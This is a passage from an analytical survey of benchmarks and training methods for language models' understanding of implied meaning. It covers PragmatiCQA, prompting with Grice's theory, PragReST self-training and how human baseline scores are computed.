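A model writing the next line for the driver who is out of petrol has to work out what the passer-by means without a list of options, and then choose a reply. It could fail at either step. But a good reply doesn't prove understanding, since "Thanks!" would suit the passer-by's remark whether or not the model had understood it.

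### Conversations between a teacher and a student

In the PragmatiCQA dataset, the model plays the person who has the information. Qi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *PRAGMATICQA*, call an answer pragmatic if it also supplies what the other person will probably want to know next. In their example, the literal answer to "Is there water on Mars?" is yes, but a knowledgeable friend would add that the water is in ice caps near the poles, because the next question would be where it is or what form it takes.

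The dataset tests whether the answerer follows Grice's maxim of quantity. This is a different skill from recovering an implicature, because someone who asks about water on Mars is not hinting at anything, and the fuller answer states everything openly.

Qi and colleagues wanted people who were curious about the answers, which is unusual in crowdsourcing because researchers normally assign the topic. They took their topics from Fandom, a site where fans write encyclopedias about subjects such as Batman, Taylor Swift and the Olympics. Before each conversation, two Mechanical Turk workers saw a list of topics and marked which they would like to teach or learn about. A program then chose the topic and roles that best suited them both. To qualify as a teacher, a worker also had to identify which five of ten page titles belonged to the topic.

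Each pair had to complete six rounds. After that, the pay per round rose as long as they kept talking. Teachers earned more than students, so students had a reason to learn enough to qualify as teachers.

The researchers let workers choose a topic in some conversations but not in others, to test whether the choice made a difference. Workers who had a choice spent 341 seconds on each question and answer, compared with 288 for those who didn't. They also completed more rounds (6.2 against 5.5), but only the difference in time was statistically reliable. Having a choice probably made people more interested, but the rising pay also gave them a reason to keep asking questions after they had lost interest.

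### One exchange, step by step

In a conversation about the video game series *The Legend of Zelda*, the student asked when the first game came out. The student couldn't see the Fandom pages, but the teacher could, and answered in three steps:

1. The teacher selected a passage that answers the question literally. It gives 1986 for Japan and 1987 for Europe and the United States.
2. The teacher selected a passage that might answer the student's next question. It explains that the game's success allowed the development of sequels and that it influenced nearly every later title.
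3. The teacher combined the two passages into a conversational reply.

The extra information is useful because a student who has just learned the date might well ask whether the game was a success.

The dataset has 881 of these conversations, with 6,873 questions and answers on 51 topics. The nine topics in the test set do not appear in the training data. Questions average 8 words, and replies average 31.

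According to Qi and colleagues, 41% of the pragmatic passages answer a likely follow-up question, 25% offer information that helps keep the conversation going, and 22% do some of both. This second kind of information may relate only loosely to the question. When a student asked whether Taylor Swift has a signature colour, the teacher didn't know, but mentioned that Swift had won a national poetry contest in fourth grade. A model couldn't predict that choice, and many people would find the reply odd.

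### How PragmatiCQA scores an answer

A system tested on PragmatiCQA has to produce the same three things as the teacher: literal passages, pragmatic passages and a reply. Qi and colleagues score the passages with F1, based on the words they share with the teacher's selection. For the pragmatic passages, they first remove whatever the teacher had already selected as the literal answer:

pragmatic F1 = F1(*P*′ − *L*, *P* − *L*)

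Here *P*′ stands for the system's pragmatic passages, *P* for the teacher's, and *L* for the teacher's literal passages. A system therefore gets no credit for repeating that the game came out in 1986. A language model scores the reply separately by estimating how probable the system's reply is given the teacher's, and how probable the teacher's is given the system's.

The researchers trained a system that searches Fandom for relevant passages and passes them to BART, a small language model, which writes the answer. With five retrieved passages, it scored 11.9 out of 100 on literal passages in the test set and 5.7 on pragmatic ones. They conclude that it missed more than 90% of the pragmatic information.

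However, the search found only about 5% of the passages that the teachers had used, so BART rarely received the passages it was supposed to select. When the system retrieved 50 passages, it found 15% of the right ones, but the pragmatic score fell slightly, to 4.9. Qi and colleagues argue from results like this that poor search can't be the whole explanation. But the literal score didn't improve either (11.1), so the experiment doesn't show that anticipating the student's needs was the main difficulty. The paper reports no test in which BART was given the teacher's pages, which would have separated the two problems. It also gives no human baseline, such as how well a second teacher's selection would match the first.

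Two of the published examples show that the pragmatic score can mean little. For the question about Taylor Swift, the system made up a passage about her bright red hair and blue eyes. The passage scored 6.7, slightly above the system's average on the development set, apparently because both passages contain the word "she".

In the other example, a student asks where Batman grew up. The teacher's pragmatic passage describes his happy and privileged life until he was about eight. The system's passage uses nearly the same words but falsely gives his age as twenty, and it still gets a high pragmatic score of 72.7. The student would never have seen the false statement, because the system's reply mentions only the mansion and the butler.

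Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a good answer may differ from the teacher's and that their measures don't test whether an answer is factually correct. DiPlomat's one-word answers have a similar weakness. Because BART is far less capable than current models, the published scores don't show how well a chatbot would do today.

### Does the reply fit what the speaker meant?

In *Is the Pope Catholic?*, Yerukola, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) tested language models' replies to remarks that aren't meant literally. They used 85 of the short stories from Hu and colleagues' study, 25 with irony and 20 each with indirect requests, flouted maxims and metaphors.

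For each story, GPT-4 wrote two plain versions of the speaker's remark, one stating the true meaning and the other the literal misreading, and then wrote a reply to each. The model being tested replied to the original remark. It passed if GPT-4 judged its reply to be more like the reply to the true meaning than the reply to the misreading, so guessing would score 50%.

Five open models, three of them from the Llama 2 family, averaged between 50% and 55%. They did best on indirect requests and scored below chance on flouted maxims.

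Some of these failures may be good replies. In one story, Annie asks Kelly how many books she plans to read over the summer, and Kelly says she has a list of a million. The prepared reply to the true meaning is "That sounds like a great plan, Kelly!" A model that answers "That's quite an ambitious reading list" fails because the prepared reply to the literal misreading also calls the plan ambitious. But that is a natural reply to a friend who is exaggerating, and arguably more natural than praising her plan.

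The items with flouted maxims have a similar problem. In one, a speaker who wants to change the subject from a bad date says what a pleasant day it is. A tactful listener might go along with this by agreeing about the weather. But that answer would probably resemble the reply to the literal remark, so a tactful model could fail the item.

Yerukola and colleagues also tried giving the models the speaker's true intention before they replied. Mistral-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, had the best result, scoring 75% when the prompt also named the type of non-literal language. It scored 60% when it had to work out the intention and write it down before replying, so inferring the intention was a large part of the difficulty.

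The researchers take the remaining errors as a sign that models have trouble using an intention even when it is available to them. Some of these errors may instead be GPT-4's mistakes in judging the replies. Nine students also judged whether Mistral's replies reflected the true intention. Pairs of students agreed on 80% of the replies on average, and GPT-4 agreed with a student on 77%. With that much disagreement, a model that always replied well could still score well below 100%.

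The same five models also took a multiple-choice version, choosing between the true intention and the literal misreading. On average, they did better at choosing than at replying. The difference was clearest for flouted maxims, which the models interpreted relatively well but had the most trouble replying to. Yerukola and colleagues found no consistent pattern across models and types of remark, so the multiple-choice scores did not reliably predict which model would reply best.

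### Replies that people rated

For *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) wrote 30 messages of the kind people send to chatbots and asked people to rate replies directly. Ten messages were requests for information, ten were requests for guidance, and ten expressed a feeling.

In the first of three experiments, 51 people and five models sorted the messages by purpose. The human participants often disagreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa of 0.41). GPT-4o matched the most common human choice on 26 of the 30 messages, while GPT-3.5 matched it on 10, about as many as random guessing would.

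In the second experiment, 84 people rated replies from five models for relevance and quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Each model had answered every message twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt describing the purpose of the message. Each person rated 20 of the resulting 300 replies and was not asked to compare replies to the same message.

Describing the purpose raised the average relevance rating from about 3.9 to 4.2 and the quality rating from about 3.6 to 3.9. Both effects were statistically reliable. As Hota and Jokinen point out, this shows that models write better replies when they are told the purpose, but not that they can infer it themselves.

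Many of the messages also leave little to infer. In one published example, a gardener whose plants keep dying asks for help starting a vegetable garden. In another, a graphic designer asks for laptop suggestions. Both requests are explicit, so the improvement may come more from general guidance about what a good reply should contain than from implicature.

One pair of replies shows that a model can identify the meaning and still fail to answer. The user writes that seeing people support a local cause has restored their faith in humanity. The model agrees warmly when the prompt supplies the purpose, but with the ordinary prompt it explains that "the user is expressing their positive feelings", which is accurate but doesn't respond to the user.

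Four models were tested in both experiments. For each one, the table shows how often it matched people's interpretation and the average quality rating of its replies. The ratings are calculated from the study's statistical estimates, assuming that the appendix lists the models alphabetically. That order fits the results described in the main text.

| Model | Matched the most common human interpretation | Quality of replies (1 to 5) |
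|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 4.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 53% | 4.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 2.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 4.0 |

GPT-4o did best on both measures, but the other models ranked differently on each. GPT-3.5 was the worst at sorting messages, but people liked its replies almost as much as GPT-4o's. Llama 2 was much better at sorting than GPT-3.5 but wrote by far the worst replies. Quality ratings also cover clarity, grammar and usefulness, so a model can earn a high rating without understanding implied meaning well.

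In the third experiment, 29 people saw ten pairs of replies side by side, and in 68% of their choices they preferred the reply written with the purpose supplied. The researchers had drawn these pairs from cases where the earlier ratings differed by more than 2 points, so the result applies only to unusually large contrasts. The preference would probably have been weaker on a random sample.

### The same models as judges and as speakers

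Using a model to judge replies is cheaper than recruiting people, but a model that judges replies well may not write good ones, and vice versa. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, tested 14 models in both roles on the same items. Two of their three tasks concern presuppositions, which are assumptions built into a sentence. For example, "How old is the current king of France?" presupposes that France has a king. None of the tasks involves implicature.

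| Task | As speaker, the model must | As judge, the model must |
|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions (German) | Answer a question without accepting its false assumption | Decide whether an answer accepts the assumption, rejects it, or is unclear |
| Choice of words (German) | Fill a gap with the better of two words, such as "the" or "a" | Decide whether a completed sentence is appropriate |
| Deduction (English) | Complete a conclusion with a colour so that it follows from the premises | Decide whether a conclusion follows |

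Each model received 504 prompts on word choice and 180 on deduction. The false-presupposition task used 990 prompts and only three models, because it needed answers that people had already labelled.

Many models, especially the smaller open ones, did better as judges than as speakers. On one set of questions with false presuppositions, Mistral-7B rejected the assumption in only 2% of its own answers but judged just over 30% of answers correctly. However, the judge's task was much easier because the prompt identified the false assumption, which the speaker had to notice unaided. Picking one of the three labels at random would also be right about a third of the time, so Mistral's score as a judge is no evidence of skill.

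The word-choice task allows a fairer comparison because the model has two options in either role. The small Qwen-3-8B judged every item correctly but chose the right word only 61.5% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but scored 86% and 82%, respectively, as judges. The ranking of these models therefore depends on whether they are tested as judges or as speakers.

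Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether a model that judged an item correctly was more likely to get the same item right as a speaker. On one set of false presuppositions, GPT-4o answered well in 97% of the cases it judged correctly and 3% of those it judged incorrectly. But on word choice, it did worse on the items it judged correctly (64%) than on the others (100%). They conclude that success in one role does not reliably predict success in the other.

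Some of the mismatch comes from formatting rather than pragmatics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge of deductions because the researchers' program could read only 5% of its answers. The rest strayed too far from the required format. GPT-5 got every deduction right in both roles, so the general advantage for judges is mainly a finding about weaker models. Whether it extends to implicature is still unknown.

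### Lists of options or open replies

Multiple-choice tests are still the cheapest to run and the most consistent to mark, but models can sometimes work out the answer from the options alone. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often answer questions from popular general benchmarks without seeing the question. When the researchers removed the options and had models write their own answers, the rankings of several models changed significantly.

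They recommend instead having another model check whether the written answer matches a reference. This agreed with human marking better than multiple choice did, and better than a judge model with no reference. This method would suit a test that asks what a speaker meant. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025), for instance, models explain a speaker's intention in their own words, and the researchers judge the explanations against reference ones, using scores out of ten and head-to-head comparisons.

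Many different replies can suit the same remark, so replies are harder to match with a reference. The two references in Yerukola and colleagues' test did not solve this problem. Giving the judge the speaker's intention and several acceptable replies would help, but people would first have to agree on the intention.

Human judges can recognize a good reply that nobody predicted, just as readers in DRInQ's writing study rated scenes without a reference. But human rating requires many people. Hota and Jokinen's 84 participants could provide only five or six ratings per reply for 30 messages. People also respond to style and length, so a high rating may not mean that the model understood the message. Asking raters a narrower question reduces this problem. Yerukola and colleagues, for example, asked whether the reply reflected the speaker's intention.

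The choice of format matters most when the aim is to compare models. For a single model, a multiple-choice score can show whether it can pick the right meaning from a list. But no study that tested the same models on both multiple-choice questions and written replies found that the rankings fully agreed, so a multiple-choice ranking is a poor basis for deciding which model will write the best replies.

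Researchers can avoid judging the wording by giving the speaker a partner and measuring whether the pair succeeds at a task. *On the Same Wavelength?*, by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, does this with a party game in which one player gives a clue and the other uses it to guess a position on a scale, such as hot to cold. A clue counts as good if the guess is close to the correct position.

*Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) applies the idea to a building task in which one model directs another and each has different information. With GPT-5.4-mini directing and GPT-4.1-mini building, the pair completed only about 8% more of the task than was already done at the start. A single builder did at least eight times as well, so coordination seems to have been a much bigger obstacle than the building. This measure needs no gold answer or judge, but a failure may come from the builder misreading a clear instruction.

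## Whether prompting and training close the gap

A model that misses an implied meaning may lack the knowledge to work it out, or it may have interpreted the words only literally. Researchers can investigate this by testing which kinds of help raise the model's score. Three recent studies tried providing a summary of Grice's theory, training on written explanations, and training on the model's own reasoning about what a speaker could have said instead.

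### Putting Grice in the prompt

In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) tested six models on 520 PragMega items covering irony, indirect requests, metaphor, flouted maxims and deceit.

One prompt lists Grice's maxims and describes how a listener infers an implied meaning when the literal words seem to break a maxim. The model has to write out its reasoning along these lines before it picks an option. A second prompt summarizes relevance theory, which holds that listeners look for the interpretation that tells them the most for the least effort. Neither prompt identifies the type of item.

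In one item, Samantha says that her fiancé John is innocent, and her father replies, "Undoubtedly, as innocent as a saint." The gold answer is that the father thinks she is wrong about John. GPT-4o answered incorrectly both when it answered directly and when it thought step by step, but got it right with every prompt that named either theory. On Grice's account, the father can hardly believe that John is a saint, so he is openly breaking the maxim of quality, and the exaggeration conveys his doubt.

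The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the average for all six models, calculated from the published scores.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 84.2 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| Think step by step | 87.7 | 61.2 | 70.8 |
| Grice's theory, summarized | 94.0 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| Relevance theory, summarized | 93.5 | 68.3 | 77.0 |
| Grice's theory, named only | 90.2 | 59.2 | 72.9 |
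| Invented theory, named only | 90.0 | 61.9 | 71.8 |
| Invented theory, summarized | 86.9 | 55.4 | 67.8 |
| Graph theory, named only | 84.0 | 56.2 | 66.9 |

The paper's largest gain over answering directly was 9.6 points, for phi-4. The Gricean summary added between 4.8 and 10.2 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting, or 7.6 on average. It helped most with irony (14 points on average) and flouted maxims (about 10), and least with metaphor (3) and deceit (2).

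Two of the smaller models did worse on deceit items with the Gricean summary than with step-by-step prompting. In one item, Henry has been watching television, and when his mother asks what he has been doing, he says, "Reading." He wants her to take him at his word, so there is no hinted meaning to find.

The invented theory holds that the physical distance between two people determines what an utterance means. Merely naming it worked almost as well as naming Grice's theory, and with 520 items a difference of one point could easily be chance. Describing the invented theory in full lowered the average, while describing Grice's raised it by more than 5 points. The description of Grice's theory must therefore be the useful part, rather than its name or the general instruction to apply a theory.

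All the prompts that ask for reasoning also ask for the same form of answer, so learning the format is an unlikely explanation. However, the Gricean summary includes a reminder that a speaker may mean something different from the literal words, and the literal option in this test is a tempting wrong answer. A one-sentence warning might have much of the same effect, as it may have had in the best PILAPS prompt.

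The gain carried over to GPT-4o, which exceeded the human score. But GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and reasoning prompts did not help Gemini-3.5-Flash in PILAPS and helped the larger models in DRInQ only a little. Sato and colleagues tested only short stories and suggest testing longer contexts next.

### Training on right and wrong explanations

In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained models to interpret implied meaning. Their dataset, ImpliedMeaningPreference, has about 66,000 indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, each with an explanation of the correct reading and another of the wrong one. They call these explanations "thoughts".

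In one exchange, someone who is thinking of buying a flat in New York is asked, "Is it crowded and busy in that area?" The reply is "It never sleeps." The researchers built the training examples in four steps:

1. They took questions, indirect answers and yes/no labels from Circa. To get more data, they had GPT-4o-mini write new indirect answers to questions from Circa and LUDWIG.
2. They gave GPT-4o-mini the exchange with its correct label, here "yes", and asked for a one-line reason. A suitable reason is that an area that never sleeps is always full of people.
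3. They tried to get a reason for "no" in the same way, but GPT-4o-mini usually argued for the correct label anyway. A linguist therefore wrote 50 templates, and a program picked one at random. A typical template claims that the reply gives related information without affirming the question.
4. They joined each reason to its label, which produced a preferred output and a rejected one.

They then compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the preferred output. In direct preference optimization, it sees both outputs and learns to favour the preferred one by reducing this loss:

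loss = −log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's current probability and its probability when training began, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one.

The table shows F1 averaged over three test sets. "Labels" means that the model learned only yes or no, without reasons.

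| Model | Untrained | Supervised, labels | Supervised, reasons | Preference, labels | Preference, reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 56.5 | 44.8 | 82.3 | 67.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 70.9 | 71.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.6 | 82.2 | 93.3 | 88.5 | 84.2 |

Preference tuning worked better than supervised training when the models learned only labels. With reasons, supervised training worked best for Llama and Gemma. The abstract reports that reasons improved accuracy by 11.12%, which is close to the average F1 gain from adding reasons across the six comparisons. More than half of that average comes from Llama's gain of 37.5 points in supervised training, where training on labels alone had made the model worse than it was before training. Without that result, the average gain is about 6 points. Gemma lost 4 points when preference tuning included reasons.

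The rejected reasons weaken the preference data because they are stock sentences that would suit almost any exchange, while the preferred reasons discuss the exchange itself. A model could learn to tell them apart by style without learning why "It never sleeps" means yes.

Sravanthi and colleagues tested whether correct reasoning mattered by training on wrong reasons instead. Scores fell sharply, with F1 as low as 2% after supervised training. That is far below chance, so the model must have given reversed or unusable answers. When Gemma was trained only on labels from Circa, without the added data, its F1 was also low, at 20%, which the researchers attribute mainly to illegible output. Training with reasons may therefore help partly by keeping the model's answers readable.

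### Does the training transfer?

The researchers also tested Gemma on tasks it had not been trained on, including one on presupposition and one on deixis, the use of words such as "here" and "you" whose reference depends on the situation. They report that Gemma scored 16.1 points higher on average after training with reasons than after training with labels.

| Gemma 2 2B, F1 | Untrained | Supervised, labels | Supervised, reasons |
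|---|---|---|---|
| Deixis | 15.8 | 4.3 | 69.3 |
| Presupposition | 17.4 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| Three inference datasets, average | 59.0 | 57.3 | 62.3 |

Much of the 65-point difference on deixis could come from how well the models followed the new answer format. The model trained on labels did worse than the untrained one. It had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", and may have kept doing so when the question called for something else.

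On presupposition, training more than doubled F1 but raised average recall only from 50.6% to 57.6%. If the task has two possible answers, always giving the same one yields an average recall of 50%. Before training, the model seems to have chosen the rarer answer nearly every time. Always choosing the more common answer would probably give an F1 of about 45, so the trained model's 44.3 is weak evidence of understanding.

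The 3-point gain on the inference datasets, which include many figurative sentences, is a more realistic estimate of how much of the training transferred. The researchers also count LUDWIG as a transfer test, although some training items reuse its questions.

The models have only 1 to 2 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B scored 93.1 on the main tests with no extra training, about the same as the best of the trained models. A later study applied a version of the method to Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Both improved slightly on LUDWIG and got slightly worse on PragMega.

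### Training on what the speaker could have said

*PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write its own training data. Its central idea is to ask what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else.

The method, PragReST, works as follows for Qwen3-14B:

1. The model lists 1,000 everyday topics, such as planning healthy meals. For each topic, it writes six short scenarios with a question and an answer, one for each of six broad types of pragmatic inference.
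2. The same model judges whether each of the 6,000 items is clear and needs inference. A program keeps the half with the highest ratings.
3. The model answers the 3,000 remaining items with a prompt that makes it compare the speaker's words with alternatives. The original model judges the answers, and 2,816 pass.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on most of these answers with the special prompt removed, so that it learns to make the comparison without being told to.
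5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes eight answers to each item. The judge rewards correct answers and a program rewards the right format. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely.

A PragMega item illustrates the comparison. Paul is late for an interview and is cleaning his shoes when he tells his wife, "I want to wear that blue shirt, but it is very creased." If he had only wanted to describe the shirt, he would have had no reason to mention wearing it. If he had decided not to wear it, he could have asked for another one. He says he wants to wear this shirt and names the one obstacle, which his wife could remove, so he is probably asking her to iron the shirt.

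The method uses no human-labelled training set, but the researchers wrote the instructions and checked the examples that guide the model's writing. They also compared the judge's decisions with human decisions on 100 answers, and the two agreed on 80%. People considered about a fifth of the answers the judge accepted to be wrong, so the model trains on some bad interpretations.

To test whether the comparison with alternatives mattered, Park and colleagues repeated the whole process with a general prompt that told the model to look beyond the literal meaning and use the context, without considering what else the speaker could have said. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-14B. MetoQA tests metonymy, in which a speaker names one thing to refer to another, such as "blue jacket" for a sailor.

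| Test | Before training | General prompt | Alternatives prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 81.7 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| LUDWIG | 82.7 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| MetoQA | 71.8 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

PragReST gained 5.5 points on average and the general version gained 3.0, so more than half of the improvement came from self-training of any kind. Considering alternatives added the clearest extra benefit on metonymy. On PragMega, it added about two correct answers. When the researchers trained PragReST three times, it averaged 85.1 on LUDWIG, less than a point above the general version's score from a single run.

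Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS-20B improved by similar amounts (5.3 and 6.7 points), so the method works on more than one model family. The researchers did not apply it to any of the strongest models. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

PragReST is less open to the format objection than ImpliedMeaningPreference because it trains the model on short written answers, while the three tests in the table use fixed options. On a fourth test, which asks for a written interpretation, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's in 67% of the comparisons that had a winner. But the reward for correct formatting may have reduced the number of unusable answers. The training items also cover such broad types of inference that few test items involve a phenomenon absent from training.

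The gain did not clearly extend to longer dialogue. In an exploratory test, the models read courtroom cross-examinations and judged whether each answer helped or harmed the witness's side. For harmful answers, the correlation with human judgments rose from 0.05 to 0.06 in the larger Qwen model and from 0 to 0.01 in the smaller one. These changes are smaller than the variation between runs, and even a correlation of 0.06 is close to none. A witness who truthfully answers "Yes" may be conceding a vital point, and recognizing this requires following the lawyer's argument as well as the witness's words.

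### Knowledge or habit

PragReST is the best evidence that models often fail to use knowledge from earlier training. Qwen wrote the scenarios, answered them and judged the answers, so its only outside source of knowledge about conversation was the researchers' instructions and examples. Training on this material still improved its results on tests written by other people. The extra training must mostly have made Qwen apply its existing knowledge more consistently.

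The Gricean prompt result supports the same conclusion, since a few hundred words about maxims contain little information about saints, sarcasm or fiancés. ImpliedMeaningPreference is harder to interpret because its models are so small and its gains can't be separated from the effects of answer format. The second problem also affects Ruis and colleagues' finding that instruction tuning helps.

The changes in PragReST's mistakes also fit this explanation. On PragMega, errors in which the model missed the speaker's purpose fell from 40 to 22, and literal misreadings fell from 30 to 15. Errors in which it inferred something the story didn't support did not fall. The training taught the model to look for an unstated meaning but not when to stop, and stopping too late was a common mistake in DRInQ.

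A model can also find the implied meaning and then reject it, as Kou and colleagues observed when Qwen3-8B interpreted "some". When they took the model's answer after the first 128 tokens of reasoning on a separate set of "some" and "or" items, accuracy rose from 1.2% to 20.5%. An instruction describing the task raised it only to 3.5%. Most answers were still literal, but the larger gain can't have come from added knowledge, because the change only cut the reasoning short.

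Training can weaken a model's tendency to infer implied meaning as well as strengthen it. Before its training on written reasoning, the open model OLMo-3 took "some" to mean "not all" in 76% of cases when answering without deliberation. Afterwards the figure was 40%. The model had probably learned to treat the sentence as a logic problem, rather than lost the information about what people usually mean by "some".

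None of this helps with an item that depends on a fact the model doesn't know, such as DiPlomat's remark about the Colorado county that both Obama and Palin visited.

The tests in all three studies also consist mostly of remarks with an implied meaning, so a model could start reading one into every remark and lose few marks. A fairer test would include remarks that are meant literally. For example, if Paul were alone when he remarked that his shirt was creased, a model should lose a mark for interpreting this as a request to iron it.

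## How the human scores were obtained, and how certain the gaps are

After PragReST training, Qwen3-14B scored within a point of people on PragMega, LUDWIG and MetoQA. Whether that makes it as good as a person depends on who took the tests and how the researchers combined the participants' answers. Studies differ on both, so a 10-point gap may not mean the same thing in two different papers.

The table compares ten datasets. The gap is the human score minus the best model's score in the main comparison, in percentage points, so a negative number means the model did better.

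| Dataset | Dialogue and number of turns | Who set the gold answer | Task and number of items | Human score | Newest model tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no test (LUDWIG) | Exams and film scripts, 2 | Researchers | Yes or no, 600 | Average individual | Gemini-3.5-Flash | About 0 |
| Circa | Crowd workers' replies, 2 | At least three of five crowd workers | Type of answer, 34,268 | None | Qwen3-8B | Unknown |
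| GRICE | Program, several | The program | Meaning, or one-word answer, 5,000 test dialogues | 20 volunteers per task | BERT | 1 (meaning), 24 (answer) |
| DiPlomat | Radio interviews, 4.1 | Crowd workers | Find and explain turns, answer questions, 4,177 dialogues | Assumed 100% on one task | ChatGPT in the original study (AwarenessBench later reused 90 items to test newer models) | Unknown |
| SwordsmanImp | Sitcom, 6.8 | Researchers | Four options, 200 | Average individual, on 32 items | GPT-4 | −1 |
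| PILAPS, extended set | Sitcoms, 3 or 4 in the published examples | Researchers, or the script for jokes | Four or five options, 60 per language | Average individual | Gemini-3.5-Flash | −10 (English), −7.5 (Chinese) |
| DRInQ, hard set | Described scene, 1 | At least four of five annotators | Five options, 400 | Probably the same annotators | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 |
| ImplicatureX, natural items | Telephone calls, several | Researchers, checked by linguists | True or false, 50 | Pooled group of five | GPT-5.4 | 18 |
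| PragmatiCQA | Crowd workers' conversations, about 8 questions each | The worker playing the teacher | Select passages and reply, 6,873 | None | BART | Unknown |
| CEI | Described scene, 1 | Three students and an adjudicator | Eight emotions, 300 | The same students | Grok-4.1-Fast | 29 (as reported) |

### Four kinds of human score

Li and colleagues assumed that people would get every item right on DiPlomat's entailment test. Such an assumption can make a gap look several times larger. On the yes/no test, GPT-4 without sample items scored about 4 points below the measured human average of 86.2%, but it would have been 18 points below an assumed 100%.

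In the yes/no test, SwordsmanImp and PILAPS, each person answers alone and the researchers average the individual scores. The average shows how a model compares with a typical participant, although the instructions affect how well participants do. Cao and colleagues told their participants to go by their first, natural interpretation and not to return to earlier answers. These instructions suit a study of everyday understanding, but the same people might have scored higher if they had been free to reconsider.

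For ImplicatureX, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compute a pooled human score by averaging five people's ratings of each item. Their results tables label this score "Human (avg.)", which is easy to mistake for the average person's score.

Pooling can raise a score considerably. Suppose five people answer true-or-false items, each is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their average individual score is 75%. If the majority's answer counts instead, the group is right whenever at least three of them are:

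10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.26 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 0.90

The group scores 90% because three people seldom slip on the same item.

A majority vote helps less when everyone finds the same items hard. If each person is right 95% of the time on half the items and 55% on the other half, the individual average is still 75%, but the majority is right only about 80% of the time. On the yes/no test, the majority of five readers matched the gold answer on 88.3% of items, 2 points above the individual average. If the readers had made mistakes independently, the majority would have matched on 98%, but they made many of the same mistakes, partly because some gold answers were wrong.

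ImplicatureX averages ratings, which cancels individual slips, as counting votes does. The paper doesn't report how each reader scored alone, so we can't tell how much averaging raised the human score. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed three or more of ten attention checks, so their baseline represents careful readers. They combined ten answers from each GPT model too, but this probably helps less than combining answers from five people, because a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes.

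The same annotators set the gold answers and supplied the human score in CEI, and probably in DRInQ. These annotators have an advantage over any model, because even an unusual reading becomes the gold answer if enough of them share it. CEI's published counts show how large this advantage can be.

### CEI: annotators marked against their own answers

Chun and colleagues wrote 300 scenarios, 60 for each of five types of indirect remark: sarcasm, mixed signals, strategic politeness, passive aggression and deflection (changing an uncomfortable subject). Each scenario describes a situation, states how the speaker and listener are related, and ends with one remark. The two are equals in 217 scenarios, and one has authority over the other in the rest.

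The annotator chooses the speaker's main emotion from joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. In one scenario, a programmer has accidentally undone most of the day's work, and a teammate sighs, "Well, that went... great." All three annotators chose sadness. Understanding the implied meaning isn't enough to answer correctly, because someone who understands that the work went badly might still choose anger and be marked wrong.

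The annotators were 15 undergraduates at Kenyon College in the United States, three for each type of remark. All three chose the same emotion for 43 scenarios, and exactly two agreed on 163. All three differed on the remaining 94, and an adjudicator picked the gold label for those. Fleiss' kappa was 0.21 overall.

Chun and colleagues compare the best model's accuracy of 25.0% with a human figure of 54%. But the 54% is the share of scenarios on which exactly two annotators agreed, which is not an accuracy score. They also report that annotators matched the gold label 61% of the time on average. That is an accuracy score, but it follows almost entirely from how the labels became gold answers. All three annotators match when they are unanimous, two match when two agree, and one matches in a three-way split if the adjudicator picks one of their labels:

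(43 × 3 + 163 × 2 + 94 × 1) / 900 = 0.61

If three people chose at random, all three would agree on 1 scenario in 64, only two would agree on 21 in 64, and all three would differ on the other 42. By this measure, they would therefore match their own gold labels 45% of the time, while a model choosing at random would score 12.5%.

Agreement between annotators better indicates what a person would score. Pairs of annotators chose the same emotion in 292 of the 900 possible comparisons, or 32%. A fourth student would probably match the gold labels somewhat more often, because those labels favour popular choices. Even so, the real gap is probably much smaller than the reported 29 points.

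The models scored poorly. Surprise is the gold label for 23% of scenarios, so a program that always answered "surprise" would score about 23%. With the basic prompt, only Llama-3.1-70B did better. DeepSeek-V3 scored 22.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score, 13.0%. Chun and colleagues compare the models only with random guessing, and conclude that the models pick up some of the speakers' meaning. The comparison with always answering "surprise" gives little support for this conclusion.

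Formatting lowered some of the scores. The researchers' program could not read 37% of Gemini's replies or 28% of GPT-5-mini's, and it marked them wrong. On the replies it could read, Gemini was right 21% of the time and GPT-5-mini 26%. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-5-mini's overall score from 18.7% to 24.3%, but it also eliminated the unreadable replies, which is enough to explain the rise.

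Models did worst on sarcasm, averaging 15%, although annotators agreed most on it. Chun and colleagues infer that models fail for different reasons than people do. They base this on only five types of remark, each with its own three annotators. Agreement may have been higher on sarcasm because the three students who annotated it happened to think alike.

### Careless answers or several valid readings?

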